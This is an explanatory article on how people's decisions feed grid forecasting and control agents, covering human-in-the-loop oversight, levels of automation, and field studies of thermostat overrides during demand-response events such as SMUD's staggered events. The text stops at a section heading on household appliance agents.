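# How people's decisions feed forecasting and control agents: interfaces, handover and oversight in shared human-AI systems

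## The ways a person's decision enters an automated system

In a shared human-AI system, software forecasts, decides or acts, while people keep some power to change what it does. Electricity grids contain many such systems. Some software predicts how much electricity a region will use, and other software schedules generators, batteries and household appliances to match. People set limits, correct predictions, approve plans and cancel some of the results. Railways, air traffic control and fleets of driverless taxis work similarly.

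Engineers call the software components agents. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) uses the word for any active piece of software that fulfils a function, from controlling a heating system's temperature to driving a car. A forecasting agent predicts a quantity, such as electricity demand, and other software or people act on the prediction. A control agent chooses or carries out actions on a physical or market system.

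Neither a forecasting agent nor a control agent has to be a learned model. *Automation* (2003), in the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, defines automation as a device or system doing by itself something that a human used to do. A thermostat that follows a fixed rule meets that definition. Other control agents are optimisers, which search through possible plans for those that score best against stated objectives and limits. GridOptions, a decision-support tool in a European grid control room, works this way. Engineers can retrain a learned model on a human correction, but a rule or an optimiser will keep doing the same thing unless somebody changes the rule, a limit or an input.

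### One hot afternoon on a grid

In an invented example, a forecasting agent predicts at two o'clock on a July afternoon that a region's demand will peak at 20,000 megawatts at six. The grid can supply 20,100 megawatts with its safety reserve intact. The operator on shift has noticed that the air is more humid than the weather service expected, and adds 200 megawatts to the forecast. Forecast demand is now 100 megawatts more than the grid can supply without using its reserve.

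A control agent searches for a way to close the gap by demand response, which means lowering or shifting electricity use when the grid needs it (each such occasion is called an event). It can raise the thermostat setting in enrolled homes so that the air conditioners run less, but only by up to two degrees and for up to three hours, limits that the programme's manager entered in the spring. The plan also depends on whether a transformer has come back from maintenance, so the agent asks the field crew. After ten minutes without a reply, it proceeds as if the transformer were still out and leaves out the homes it supplies. The resulting plan covers 125,000 homes and is expected to cut demand by 0.8 kilowatts per home, or 100 megawatts in total. An engineer reviews and approves the plan at three o'clock.

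At five, the automated system raises the thermostats' temperature settings. At ten past six, a householder who finds the living room too warm presses "cancel", and the air conditioner starts again.

One cancellation reduces the planned savings by 0.8 kilowatts, which is negligible for the grid. If one home in ten cancels, a tenth of the planned reduction is lost at the hour of peak demand. The reduction achieved, called curtailment, is hard to measure afterwards because meters record only what customers used. It has to be calculated against a baseline, which is an estimate of what they would have used without the event.

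*Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) describes control rooms where operators receive forecasts in five-minute steps for the next few hours. The operators make many manual entries, look for remedies largely by hand, guided mostly by experience, and check them in a simulator. The researchers, who work for the French transmission operator RTE, want software to take over some of this work but leave the human operator responsible for the grid.

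### Five kinds of human input

Five people could have changed what happened that afternoon, each through a different kind of input.

| Kind of input | Who gives it in the example | What the software receives | When | Is the reason recorded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a goal or limit | Programme manager | Numbers: two degrees, three hours | Months before | In the programme's rules, outside the software |
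| Correcting a forecast | Grid operator | A number: plus 200 megawatts | After the forecast, before any action | Only if the operator types a note |
| Choosing or approving an action | Engineer | A yes or no, or a choice from a list | Before the action | No, only a name and a time |
| Overriding an action | Householder | A cancel signal, or a new setting | During the action | No |
| Answering an agent's question | Field crew | A yes or no, or silence | When the software asks | In part, since the question fixes the subject |

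A limit applies to every later plan, including plans that the person who set it never sees. The manager who typed "two degrees" in April was not reacting to any particular output and has nothing to do on the afternoon itself.

Correcting a forecast is the least direct of the five ways and, in this example, has the largest effect. The operator didn't adjust any thermostats, but without the extra 200 megawatts in the forecast there would have been no shortfall and no event. The operator added them because of humidity, but could have added the same amount out of caution after a bad week. A forecasting agent that receives only the figure doesn't know the reason, so it can't tell whether the forecast needs a better weather input or may have been right already.

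How much an approval conveys depends on what else the engineer could have done. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes software whose specific advice a person can accept, reject or modify. An engineer who simply approves a single plan may have studied it carefully or only glanced at it. A choice among several plans conveys more because it shows which trade-off the engineer preferred, such as disconnecting fewer homes for longer rather than more homes for a shorter time.

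A system can also treat a person's lack of response as input. The agent had a rule for what to do when the crew did not answer. Almost none of the other householders pressed "cancel" either. Some were comfortable, some had not noticed, and some were out. Software that logs "no override" records them all the same way.

### What a single override can mean

The householder's press is a command to cool the house now. It is also data for the next forecast, since the software that predicts how much reduction an event will yield has to allow for people who drop out. Finally, it is evidence of a preference, because it suggests that this household dislikes warm evenings more than it likes the programme's payment.

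The third use has a worked-out theory. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, wrote about robots, and one of their cases is a person who switches a robot off in a panic. The robot should stop, obviously. It should also take the press as information that whatever it was about to do was very bad. Their method begins by listing the options the person had: press the button, or do nothing. It then matches each option to a course of events. Pressing gives the robot's behaviour up to that moment followed by inactivity, and doing nothing gives the path that the robot had planned. Finally it assumes that people tend to pick the better course, though not infallibly. Carried over to the thermostat, the probability of a cancellation is

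P(cancel) = exp(β·R_cancel) / [exp(β·R_cancel) + exp(β·R_event)]

where R_cancel is the value to the household of an evening with the event cut short, R_event is the value of sitting through it, and β expresses how reliably the person picks the better of the two. Bayes' rule then runs the formula backwards, from the observed press to the values behind it.

Suppose the software initially gives equal probability to two descriptions of the household: either the family minds the heat, and cutting the event short is worth two points more to them than enduring it, or they like the payment, and cutting it short is worth two points less. With β at 1, a single press raises the probability of "minds the heat" from 50 to about 88 per cent. With β at 0.25, which describes someone who often presses for no good reason, the probability rises only to 62 per cent. How far one press shifts the estimate therefore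 depends heavily on the value of β that the designers assumed beforehand.

The list of options is also an assumption. Jeon and colleagues warn that designers may get the options wrong when they can't be observed directly, which makes the inference less accurate. For example, a householder may have wanted the house one degree cooler when the app offered only "cancel". The same formula also treats silence as a preference for the event, which is a mistake if the house was empty.

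This problem has occurred with real thermostats. The Nest thermostat, according to its maker, starts with an empty heating and cooling schedule and fills it in by learning the household's routines and preferences from user inputs and other sensor data. *Learning from a Learning Thermostat* (Yang and Newman, 2013) reports interviews with 23 people who lived with one, ten of whom also took part in a three-week diary study. They liked it overall but found the intelligent features less useful and less intuitive than they had expected, partly because the device could not infer the intent behind the behaviour it sensed. This small study of a product more than a decade old is good evidence that the problem arises, but it doesn't show how often. The paper also proposes "exception flagging", a way for people to mark some behaviour as out of the ordinary.

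An exception can be a clear command and useful forecasting data but poor evidence of what a person usually prefers. Suppose the householder cancelled because a feverish grandchild was visiting. The command is still clear. As evidence of preference, the button press is almost worthless because the child goes home tomorrow, and software that treats it as a lasting preference will keep the house cool on evenings when nobody needs it to. The press still counts in full for the forecast, because other households will have visitors too and the forecasting agent has to allow for some cancellations, whatever their causes. A "just for today" button should therefore remove the press from the preference model but leave it in the forecaster's data.

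If the control agent acts on the preferences it infers and stops calling on households that tend to cancel, the remaining households will cancel less often than past events suggest. The forecast will then underestimate the reduction until someone corrects the record to account for the households that have left.

### In the loop, on the loop, and what happens in silence

Nothing happens until the engineer approves it, whereas the thermostat adjusts itself and the householder can only stop it. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, treat this as the crucial distinction in overseeing AI in critical infrastructure. With a human in the loop, an action waits for a person's decision, while with a human on the loop, the agents act by themselves and a person supervises, sets limits or intervenes. They also describe a "human in command", who sets goals, limits and escalation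 thresholds, as the programme manager did. They reserve full automation for routine work and for jobs such as millisecond load balancing, where people are too slow.

The term "human in the loop" is used in different ways. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) applies it to anyone actively integrated into the AI's operating cycle, which would also include the operator who corrects forecasts. The narrower meaning is more useful for following a decision because it specifies what happens when the person does not respond. The action does not happen if that person is in the loop, but it goes ahead if they are on the loop.

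Designers can soften either rule with a fallback, which is what the agent does if the person does not answer in time. The transformer question had a cautious fallback, which was to assume that the equipment was still out. Assuming that it was back would have put more homes into the plan but risked relying on equipment that was still out. Whoever sets the fallback is in effect deciding in advance for the person who fails to reply. Leyli-abadi and colleagues use "falling back" in another sense, to mean that a highly automated system that develops a fault drops to a lower level of automation and lets people intervene in finer detail.

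That drop is a handover, the transfer of a decision or of control between an agent and a person, in either direction. Engineers met a practical difficulty with handover early, in remote-controlled underwater arms. A person steered the arm by moving a matching control arm, and a computer could take over for routine sequences. When the person wanted control back, the two arms were often in different positions, and the system had to resolve the mismatch before work could continue. On a grid, the mismatch is between what the software has done and what the operator understands, so someone who takes over at ten past six has to reconstruct what the software has been doing since two.

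### Levels of automation

The field's best-known scale also comes from research on those underwater machines. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people and computers could divide the control of remote undersea vehicles and set out ten levels of automation. At the lowest level the person does the whole job, and at the highest the computer decides and acts alone. At one of the middle levels the computer acts only if the person approves, and at the next it acts unless the person stops it in time.

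A single scale of automation levels describes the grid on the hot afternoon poorly, because different parts of the work are automated to different degrees. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four functions that designers can automate separately: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. In the example, meters collect the data without human help, the forecast is automatic but can be corrected, the decision requires an engineer, and the action is automatic but can be cancelled. Parasuraman and colleagues also cautioned that automation changes what people do and does not merely replace it, so an operator who no longer computes the forecast must now judge when it is wrong.

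The ladder has stayed popular anyway. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. Critics object to its implication that every gain in automation must reduce human control. Marot and colleagues encountered this problem with the five grades of automation used for urban railways, which range from manual driving without automatic protection to unattended trains. The assistant they wanted for grid operators was nearest to the semi-automatic grade, but they described it as a separate level because its purpose was to make the operator better at the job, while the railway grades progress towards having no operator.

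### Trust, reliance and oversight

Trust is a person's attitude to an agent, while reliance is whether they follow it. An engineer who distrusts the plan may still approve it because the peak is three hours off and there is no time to build another. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020) further distinguishes complying with a decision that the software proposes, as the engineer can, from relying on an action that it is already taking, as the householder can. The paper also reports that software which only gathers and analyses information can improve human performance even when it is as little as 70 per cent reliable. Matching people's trust to the software's actual reliability matters more when the software decides or acts, because a person who trusts a faulty decision will carry it out.

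The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one human operator who monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) considers oversight effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe, and describes three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this. People may take over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. They may detect its errors and decide whether to override them. Or they may intervene only on the errors, up to the point where person and software together do better than either would alone.

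That last standard is strict because intervening has its own risks. The operator's 200 megawatts may have averted a shortage or may have warmed 125,000 homes unnecessarily. Oversight quality is how well a person's review stops the agent's errors without spoiling its correct decisions. An engineer who approves everything spoils no correct decisions but also stops no errors.

Gaube and colleagues also distinguish real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, which reviews behaviour over days or weeks and leads to retraining or redesign. As a command, the householder's cancellation is real-time oversight. It contributes to systemic oversight only if somebody collects and studies such cancellations.

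The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems, but it does not forbid fully automated operation. Sharma and Pursiainen note that high-risk systems include AI used as a safety component in supplying electricity. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can leave people responsible for preventing harm with no real means of doing so. An engineer would be in that position if they had an "approve" button and two minutes to decide, but could not see the humidity reading behind the extra 200 megawatts.

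## Thermostat overrides and the forecast of available load reduction

The plan for the invented July afternoon used a constant reduction of 0.8 kilowatts per home throughout the event. Real homes usually deliver more than that at the start of an event and much less by the end. Overrides are one cause of the decline, so both their number and their timing affect the forecast.

### What happens in a home during an event

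A utility usually announces an event in advance, often the day before, and then sends a signal to the thermostats through their makers' servers. Not every thermostat acts on it. Bourg, Godinez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, tested events in 63 California homes. Some thermostats rejected the signal because the owner had switched them off or to heating. Others had lost their Wi-Fi connection and did not respond. One brand let owners hold a temperature permanently, which can also block the signal. A forecast that starts from the number of enrolled customers will therefore be too high even if nobody overrides their thermostat.

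Before a demand response event, the software sometimes cools the home below its usual temperature. Tomat, Vellei and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding patterns of thermostat overrides after demand response events*, found such pre-cooling in about 30 per cent of the 1,509 events they studied, counting each home's part in an event separately. The control agent then raises the temperature setting, most often by 2.2°C in their data, and the air conditioner stops until the room warms to the new setting. When it restarts, the saving shrinks even if nobody touches the thermostat, though the air conditioner still uses less electricity than it would have at the old setting. The saving shrinks further when people become uncomfortable and override the new setting. At the end of the event, the old setting returns and the air conditioners work hard to remove the built-up heat.

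Users TCP's *Encouraging customers to take up DR-enrolled smart thermostats* (2026), a trial report from an international research collaboration on energy use, reports hourly electricity use around events that the Ontario utility Hydro One called in summer 2024. In the last hour before an event, enrolled homes used 12 per cent more than homes outside the programme. They used 35 per cent less in the first hour of the event, then 30, 20 and 19 per cent less in the next three. Afterwards they used 15 to 17 per cent more for two hours, and the excess took about eight hours to disappear.

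The report's hourly estimates add up to savings of about 2.1 kilowatt-hours per home over the four event hours, but extra use in the hour before and the three hours after offset half of that. A utility with a short, expensive peak may still find this worthwhile, but its forecast for the rest of the evening has to include the extra load. Households chose whether to enrol, so the comparison could partly reflect existing differences between them. A second calculation that adjusted for differences on ordinary days gave almost identical savings during the event.

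### Why published override rates run from 6 to 39 per cent

*A data-driven study of thermostat overrides during demand response events* (Sarran, Gunay and colleagues, 2021) found an override rate of 12.9 per cent across 6,389 North American thermostats in the summer of 2019. The average event began around three in the afternoon and lasted three hours. *Exploring thermostat override behavior during direct load control events* (2023) reports a rate of 35 per cent. Both studies used data donated for research by owners of ecobee thermostats, so brand does not explain the difference.

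Much of the difference may come from what each study counted. Sarran and colleagues counted events that users interrupted before the scheduled end. Tomat and colleagues, using the same donated data, also counted events where users changed the setting beforehand. These customers were notified the day before an event, and some turned the temperature down in preparation and held it there. When the event ended, the thermostat returned to that cooler setting instead of the normal schedule. With both groups included, users had adjusted 38.5 per cent of events. In the five events that reached the most homes, only about 13 per cent were interruptions. It is unclear from the wording whether that means 13 per cent of all events or of the adjusted ones, but on either reading most adjustments came before the event, so software that logs only cancellations misses them.

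Override rates also vary across other programmes. *Quantifying the Impact of Participant Override Behavior on a Summer Demand Response Program* (Craig, Vaishnav and Wildstein, 2022) found that roughly 15 per cent of participants left each event in a Southern California programme. *Shifting Space Conditioning Load* (2021) reports that people in a pilot for electric cooperatives opted out of 13 per cent of summer events and 6 per cent of winter ones.

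| Study | Homes or thermostats | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarran and colleagues | 6,389, summer 2019 | Interrupting an event | 12.9% |
| Tomat and colleagues | 990, summers up to 2019 | Changing the setting before or during an event | 38.5% |
| *Exploring thermostat override behavior during direct load control events* | Donated ecobee data | Overriding the utility's setting | 35% |
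| Craig and colleagues | 403, summer 2019 | Leaving an event | About 15% |
| *Shifting Space Conditioning Load* | Cooperative pilot | Opting out | 13% summer, 6% winter |

The override rate also depends on the denominator. If 100 thermostats get a signal, 20 reject it and 10 owners later cancel, the rate is 10 per cent of the thermostats called or 12.5 per cent of those that responded. Bourg and colleagues say that utility programmes routinely drop people who opt out often or save little, and suspect that this helps explain why utilities consider opt-outs rare. A low rate in such a programme is a poor guide to how often newly recruited customers will override.

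### Who overrides, and how soon

People's habits are a strong predictor of whether they will override their thermostats during an event. Sarran and colleagues found that the override rate depended particularly on how often people changed their settings on ordinary days, along with outdoor temperature, the length of the event and previous experience of events. A US national laboratory's study of about 5,000 households, *Factors Affecting Override Behavior during Demand Flexibility from High-Resolution Smart Thermostat Data* (2022), also found that a history of overrides was critical, and that semi-detached homes generally had the highest override rates. A forecasting agent can use such records to estimate each customer's chance of overriding, but a new programme has no records. To deal with this, *Exploring thermostat override behavior during direct load control events* sorted users into "compliant"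 and "non-compliant" groups from their general behaviour and preferences, without data from earlier events.

People can react quickly to a change in their thermostat setting. A Northeastern University dissertation, *Data-driven modeling of dynamic occupant thermostat override behavior for demand response applications* (2025), examined 1,400 single-occupant homes. The median response came within 15 minutes when the setting changed by 8°F (about 4.4°C) and within 30 minutes when it changed by 2°F (about 1.1°C). These figures do not measure how many people react. The dissertation proposes that discomfort accumulates until a person acts, so a small change that lasts a long time can have the same result as a large, brief one. In tests on 634 thermostats, personalised models built on this idea did better on one of two statistical measures than models based on a fixed comfort range or a fixed delay,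 and all three performed similarly on the other.

Temperature alone doesn't explain the overrides. Tomat and colleagues found that homes warmed by about 0.6°C during events that users adjusted and 0.7°C during events they left alone, and concluded that warming was not the main cause. But the adjusted group includes people who had cooled the house beforehand, so this is a weak test of why someone cancels halfway through. A room is also unlikely to warm by several degrees in 15 minutes, so some of the fast reactions to an 8°F change may have been to the number on the display or the sound of the air conditioner stopping.

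If people differ this much, raising every thermostat by the same amount will be too much for some and less than others would accept. *Impact analysis of personalized thermostat demand response*, a preliminary analysis, notes that events may raise settings by 2 to 6°F for hours regardless of comfort. It proposes choosing each household's increase from a model of its past behaviour.

### What overrides cost the grid

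Estimates of the loss differ even more than the override rates. Sarran and colleagues found that the share of the expected reduction lost to overrides was of the same order of magnitude as the override rate. Craig and colleagues calculated that a 15 per cent override rate halved the savings in cooling load. The loss was smallest in the first hour, and by the last hour the overrides had pushed the cooling load above what it would have been without the programme.

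A small calculation shows how both results could arise. Suppose that 100 homes each save 0.8 kilowatts and 15 of them cancel. If the 15 simply return to normal use, the total saving falls from 80 to 68 kilowatts, a loss of 15 per cent. But a home that has just cancelled is warmer than usual, so its air conditioner has to catch up. If each of the 15 uses 1 kilowatt more than it would have without the event, the total falls to 53 kilowatts, a loss of about a third. In the tests by Bourg and colleagues, people who opted out tended to choose a setting about one degree past their setting before the event, so their air conditioners would take longer to catch up. Craig and colleagues also worked from a model of each home's cooling load, which may explain part of the disagreement.

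For a grid planner, the timing matters more than the total. Planners rate a resource by how much perfectly dependable generation it could replace without making the grid less reliable. On that measure, Craig and colleagues found that overrides cut the programme's contribution from 34 to 25 per cent of its nominal capacity, so planners could count on 25 megawatts instead of 34 from a nominal 100-megawatt programme. In a later paper, *Participant Overrides Can Halve the Reliability Value of Direct Load Control Programs*, the same researchers (Wildstein, Craig and Vaishnav, 2023) compared programme designs. They found that overrides hardly mattered for one-hour events in California but could remove 60 per cent of the reliability value when events lasted three or four hours.

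Simulations that omit overrides will overestimate the available load reduction. In a 2025 talk, *Effects of occupant thermostat override behavior on residential demand response*, Kaspar presented simulations of ten Quebec homes in winter, with and without overrides. When occupants could override, they did so in about 21 per cent of demand response events, and the homes still used 17 per cent less electricity at peak times.

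How honest it is depends on the model of the occupants. In an earlier paper on Quebec homes, Kaspar, Ouf and Eicker (2024), in *Data-Driven Occupant-Thermostat Override Models for Winter Heating in Quebec*, estimated the chance that someone would turn up the heating within the next hour as

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b·T)))

where T is the indoor temperature in °C, and a and b come from the data. For occupants they call "average", in the morning or evening, a is 17.8 and b is −1.03. The chance is then about 2 per cent at 21°C and 15 per cent at 19°C. For "tolerant" occupants it is only 3 per cent at 19°C. Kaspar and colleagues had data from 701 homes but fitted the model to 119, which they chose because the occupants tended to turn up the heating when it was cold indoors. That leaves out many people who adjust the thermostat from habit, although Sarran and colleagues found habit to be one of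 the best predictors of overriding.

*Smart Tech, Dumb Humans* (Brandon, Clapp and colleagues, 2021) reports two field experiments that found a similar gap between models and behaviour in everyday energy use, outside demand-response events. A randomly chosen half of 1,379 Californian households were offered a free smart thermostat. Over 18 months the thermostats had no detectable effect on electricity or gas use, and the data ruled out electricity savings above 4.3 per cent. Manufacturers had cited savings of 10 to 23 per cent. Engineering studies often compare an ideally programmed smart thermostat with an old one held at a fixed temperature. Users in the experiments programmed sensible schedules but often overrode them with settings that used more energy.

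The finding of no average saving is credible because assignment was random. The explanation for it has weaker support, because Brandon and colleagues based it on a comparison of households that used the thermostat differently, and those households may also have differed in other ways. Some of the most energy-conscious users did save a significant amount.

### Measuring the reduction in Sacramento

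The Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD), a community-owned utility in California, has run a thermostat programme since 2022, which grew from about 5,000 participants in the first summer to more than 28,000 in 2025. SMUD can call up to 15 events a summer, of up to four hours each, and customers can always override them. Liddell, Austin and Chakraborty (2026) evaluated the first four summers in *Smart Thermostat DR Gets a Makeover*. Two of the three work for SMUD and the third for a consultancy, but they report disappointing results as well as good ones.

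Many programmes estimate a customer's baseline, the electricity they would have used if no event had been called, from their recent use, for example by averaging the five hottest of the last ten days without an event. Utilities call events on the hottest days, so the days in the average are usually cooler than the event day. This makes the baseline too low, so the calculated reduction is too small. A forecasting agent trained on those figures would underestimate the programme's reduction on the days when the utility needs it most.

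Liddell and colleagues used a matched comparison instead. For each event they selected five earlier weekdays with temperatures close to that of the event day. They then paired every ordinary participant with the non-participant whose hourly use between 3 and 9 p.m. on those days was most similar, using each non-participant only once. The reduction in each hour is

curtailment = (t0 − t1) − (c0 − c1)

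where t0 is the participants' average use on the matching days, t1 is their use during the event, and c0 and c1 are the same two quantities for the comparison group.

Suppose that at six o'clock participants used an average of 2.5 kilowatts per home on the matching days and 2.3 during the event. The comparison group used 2.4 on the matching days and 2.9 on the event day because of the heat. The curtailment is (2.5 − 2.3) − (2.4 − 2.9) = 0.7 kilowatts per home. A baseline taken only from the participants' earlier use would give 0.2. Across 10,000 homes, the calculated reduction would be 2 megawatts instead of the true 7.

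The method assumes that, without an event, the participants' use would have risen with the heat as much as their neighbours' did. Pairing homes by past use makes this plausible but can't guarantee it, since two homes that use the same amount at 35°C may differ at 40°C. The result also combines all the causes of a higher t1, so a planner can't tell from it whether to fix overrides or air conditioners that restart at the new setting.

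Finding enough comparable homes is easier for a utility than for a small company. Bourg and colleagues tried to build a comparison group from homes in their trial whose thermostats had rejected the signal. Those homes consistently used less electricity than the ones that responded, so their use was a poor estimate of what the responding homes would have used without the signal.

### Spreading the reduction over the evening

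SMUD wanted a level reduction because of the rules for resource adequacy, which require utilities to have enough dependable capacity for the peak. A resource must perform for four hours, and only its lowest hour counts. Planners use the resource to replace a power station that could run all evening, so a large saving from the thermostats in the first hour doesn't make up for a gap in the fourth. SMUD's planning software also couldn't properly represent a resource that varied from hour to hour.

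The solution was to stagger the start, calling some homes at the beginning and others an hour or more later. In an invented group of 100 homes, average savings per home fall from 1.3 kilowatts in the first hour after a home starts to 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 in the next three. If all the homes start together, savings average 0.7 kilowatts over the four hours and 0.3 in the lowest hour. If 50 start in the first hour, 20 in the second and 15 in each of the last two, the hourly averages over all 100 homes are 0.65, 0.61, 0.59 and 0.55. The savings in the lowest hour nearly double because new homes start every hour, but the overall average drops to 0.6 because the late starters save nothing while they wait.

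SMUD's actual events behaved much like this.

| Events | Group | Highest hour (kW per home) | Lowest hour | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, four events of four hours | Normal | 1.32 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| | Staggered | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| 2024, three events of three hours | Normal | 1.26 | 0.48 | 0.82 |
| | Staggered | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| 2025, one three-hour event that SMUD arranged | Normal | 1.14 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
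| | Staggered | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.61 |

For 10,000 homes in the four-hour events of 2024, staggering raised the load reduction in the lowest hour from 3.4 to 4.8 megawatts, a 41 per cent increase in countable capacity. The average reduction fell from 7.0 to 5.4 megawatts, so the homes saved 21.6 megawatt-hours over four hours instead of 28. Whether staggering is worthwhile depends on what the utility is paid for. Liddell and colleagues point out that the need for a flat profile comes from the rules and software, not the grid itself. If the rules gave credit for a single hour, the utility could count the strong first hour of a normal event. They also suggest raising each home's setting gradually over several hours, which might flatten the profile without leaving homes idle.

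### Customers who pay more during events

A smaller group of SMUD's customers agreed to a critical peak price as well as automatic control. They paid an extra 50 cents per kilowatt-hour during events in return for a 2-cent discount in most other summer hours. From 2023 to 2025, they cut their load by an average of 0.98 kilowatts during normal events, compared with 0.74 for everyone else. In the fourth hour, their reduction was about twice as large.

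The price may have discouraged overrides, since a household that returned from curtailed to normal use would have added about a kilowatt, at an extra cost of roughly 50 cents an hour. But the strong reduction in the fourth hour could equally have come from better insulation or from switching off other appliances. Recruitment may also have biased the result. SMUD recruited mainly people whose past use suggested that they would save money on the new price without changing anything, which meant people who already used less electricity on summer afternoons. Others had asked to join and may have been unusually willing to make an effort. Low afternoon use should make a further reduction harder, while enthusiasm should make it easier, so the direction of the bias is unclear.

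An experiment with another utility gives some reason to doubt that price has much effect. In *Take the Load Off*, Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2025) randomly varied the reward for cutting use and found no significant gain from roughly doubling it. But going from no event price to 50 cents differs from doubling an existing reward. Liddell and colleagues recommend a trial in which SMUD randomly assigns customers to one design or the other after they enrol. In 2026, SMUD opened the price to all participants, which removes the restriction on who can join, but customers still choose for themselves.

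### Sorting customers by what they saved before

On one day in August 2025, SMUD itself decided which customers to call on and for how long. It looked at each customer's estimated hourly savings in past events. Customers who had saved in the first two hours of a three-hour event but not in the third went into a two-hour group. Those who had consistently saved in every hour stayed eligible for the full length.

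The staggered group did no better than the normal group in the lowest hour, which is the one that counts. Both groups had 0.50 kilowatts in that hour, and the staggered group's average was lower, at 0.61 kilowatts against 0.80. This was a single event, and the evaluators had reason to think the customers in the normal group might behave differently, so the result provides little evidence about whether the sorting works.

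The sorting could also harm later forecasts, although this is an inference and Liddell and colleagues don't report such an effect. A customer in the two-hour group has a normal thermostat setting in the third hour, so the utility learns nothing new about what they would have saved then. If the original judgement was wrong, later staggered events won't correct it.

Wrong judgements are likely because a single home's electricity use varies a lot. Suppose a household saves 0.4 kilowatts in the third hour, but the estimate for one event has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.8 kilowatts, an amount that turning on an oven can add. The estimate will then be zero or below in about 31 per cent of events. Averaging four events halves the error, but the utility would still misjudge about 16 per cent of such households.

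The utility can usually correct the opposite mistake at the next event, when a household wrongly kept in the long group provides another third-hour measurement. Wrong removals therefore accumulate, and over the years the pool of customers considered good for long events becomes too small. The pool's averages may look steadily better, because the sorting has removed the doubtful cases.

So far the loss can only be partial, because three of the six events in 2025 were not staggered and still provided information about later hours. The risk would grow if SMUD staggered every event, but SMUD could keep learning by calling some randomly chosen members of the short group for the full event. With 500 such homes and the same error of 0.8 kilowatts per home, the group's average third-hour saving would have a standard error of about 0.04 kilowatts. This would show whether the group as a whole could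 deliver more than its record suggests, though reclassifying each home would take many more events. The database should also mark an untested third hour as missing, not as a saving of zero.

### Notice, ease of cancelling and reasons

The default has the largest measured effect of any interface choice. Bailey and colleagues worked with a Canadian utility for 17 months and gave each household its own random schedule of events. In one programme, the utility turned down the household's heaters, water heater or car charger unless the household pressed a button to prevent it, and these homes cut their use by 26.3 per cent. Households in a second programme had the same equipment and could control it from their phones, but they had to act themselves and saved only 4.8 per cent. A third group without the equipment saved 5.3 per cent.

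The automatic programme still worked although its members could easily cancel. Even on days when they never opened the app, their homes saved about 22 per cent. This is excellent for the forecast, but it means that much of the reduction came from people who may not have been paying attention. *Who Programs Their Thermostat and How* (Méndez, Meier and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in everyday use, where 63 per cent of 1,263 Californian households kept the factory schedules and apparently never revisited their settings.

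A utility could make it harder or impossible to cancel an event. One of the two thermostat brands that Bourg and colleagues tested can block overrides, but they left that function off. Blocking overrides would make the load reduction from enrolled participants more predictable, but Tomat and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people are much more willing to enroll when they can cancel an event.

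Advance notice lets people plan, and Tomat and colleagues observed that some use it to cool the house before the event. It can also affect the baseline, because customers who learn of an event while the days that set their baseline are still running could use more electricity on purpose, then collect a reward for returning to normal. Bailey and colleagues sent notices 21 hours and 2 hours ahead, and chose 21 hours as the maximum to prevent this.

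Too many notices may be worse than too few. In one test by Bourg and colleagues, the software sent a new temperature every hour to follow the electricity price, and participants got up to seven notices in a single control period. No thermostat completed all the signals on any test day. The researchers attribute this partly to fatigue with the notices, but the temperature also changed every hour, so the test can't separate the two effects. In another part of the study, none of the interviewed users of the other brand had seen the notices in the app or on the device.

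Pre-cooling is usually assumed to make events more comfortable and overrides rarer. In the same study, which alternated days with and without pre-cooling, opt-outs were slightly more common on the pre-cooled days. Some participants said they felt the warmth more after the house had been cold. The study included too few homes to refute the assumption, but the result is a reason to test it properly.

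There is less evidence about partial overrides. The automatic programme in the Canadian experiment let people withdraw all their devices before an event or single devices during one, so someone who wanted a warm living room could still leave the water heater off. Bailey and colleagues did not test the single-device option separately. In the California trial, "partial opt-out" meant only that the customer left before the event ended. A "one degree cooler" button might keep some of those customers in the event.

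Asking people why they override the thermostat has the least evidence behind it. The device records in the California trial did not include reasons or distinguish a person's change from one made by another smart-home system. Knowing the reason would help to separate the uses of an override as a command, as forecasting data and as evidence of preference. Some owners already provide a little of this information unprompted when they name their thermostat schedules. Méndez and colleagues found 514 such custom names, including "movie time", "flex alert" and "bedtime". The wording helped to predict temperature settings and running times after accounting for the weather and the type of household. But custom names covered less than 6 per cent of the recorded hours, so a utility that wants reasons from most of its customers would have to ask for them. Asking would also make cancelling take longer,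 so any later fall in overrides could reflect the extra effort rather than greater comfort.

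## Household agents that schedule appliances and charging

People can override a thermostat after the control agent has acted, or they can tell an agent beforehand what they want and let it work out when to heat the house, run the washing machine or charge the car. To schedule these tasks, the agent needs facts that only the household knows, such as when somebody will need clean clothes, but people often know these less precisely than the software requires.

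About a decade ago, researchers at the University of Southampton, with colleagues in Nottingham and Zurich, built three household agents and tested them in British homes. The trials simulated a future in which electricity prices change daily or every quarter of an hour. To make these prices matter, the researchers gave each household a budget of £30 to £100, subtracted the cost of the energy it used, and let it keep the rest.

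| Trial | Homes | Duration | What the household told the agent | What the agent could do by itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laundry | 10 | At least a month | The programme and time of the next wash | Charge a simulated battery |
| Tariffs, first trial | 10 | 14 days | Tomorrow's electricity use, if it wished | Switch tariff, if allowed |
| Tariffs, second trial | 12 | 6 weeks | The same | The same |
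| Heating | 30 | 4 weeks | Temperatures and heating hours | Change the temperature setting with the price |

The samples were small, and the researchers recruited the tariff participants partly through personal contacts. The trials are therefore better evidence of how people deal with an agent than of how much money it saves.

### Booking a wash

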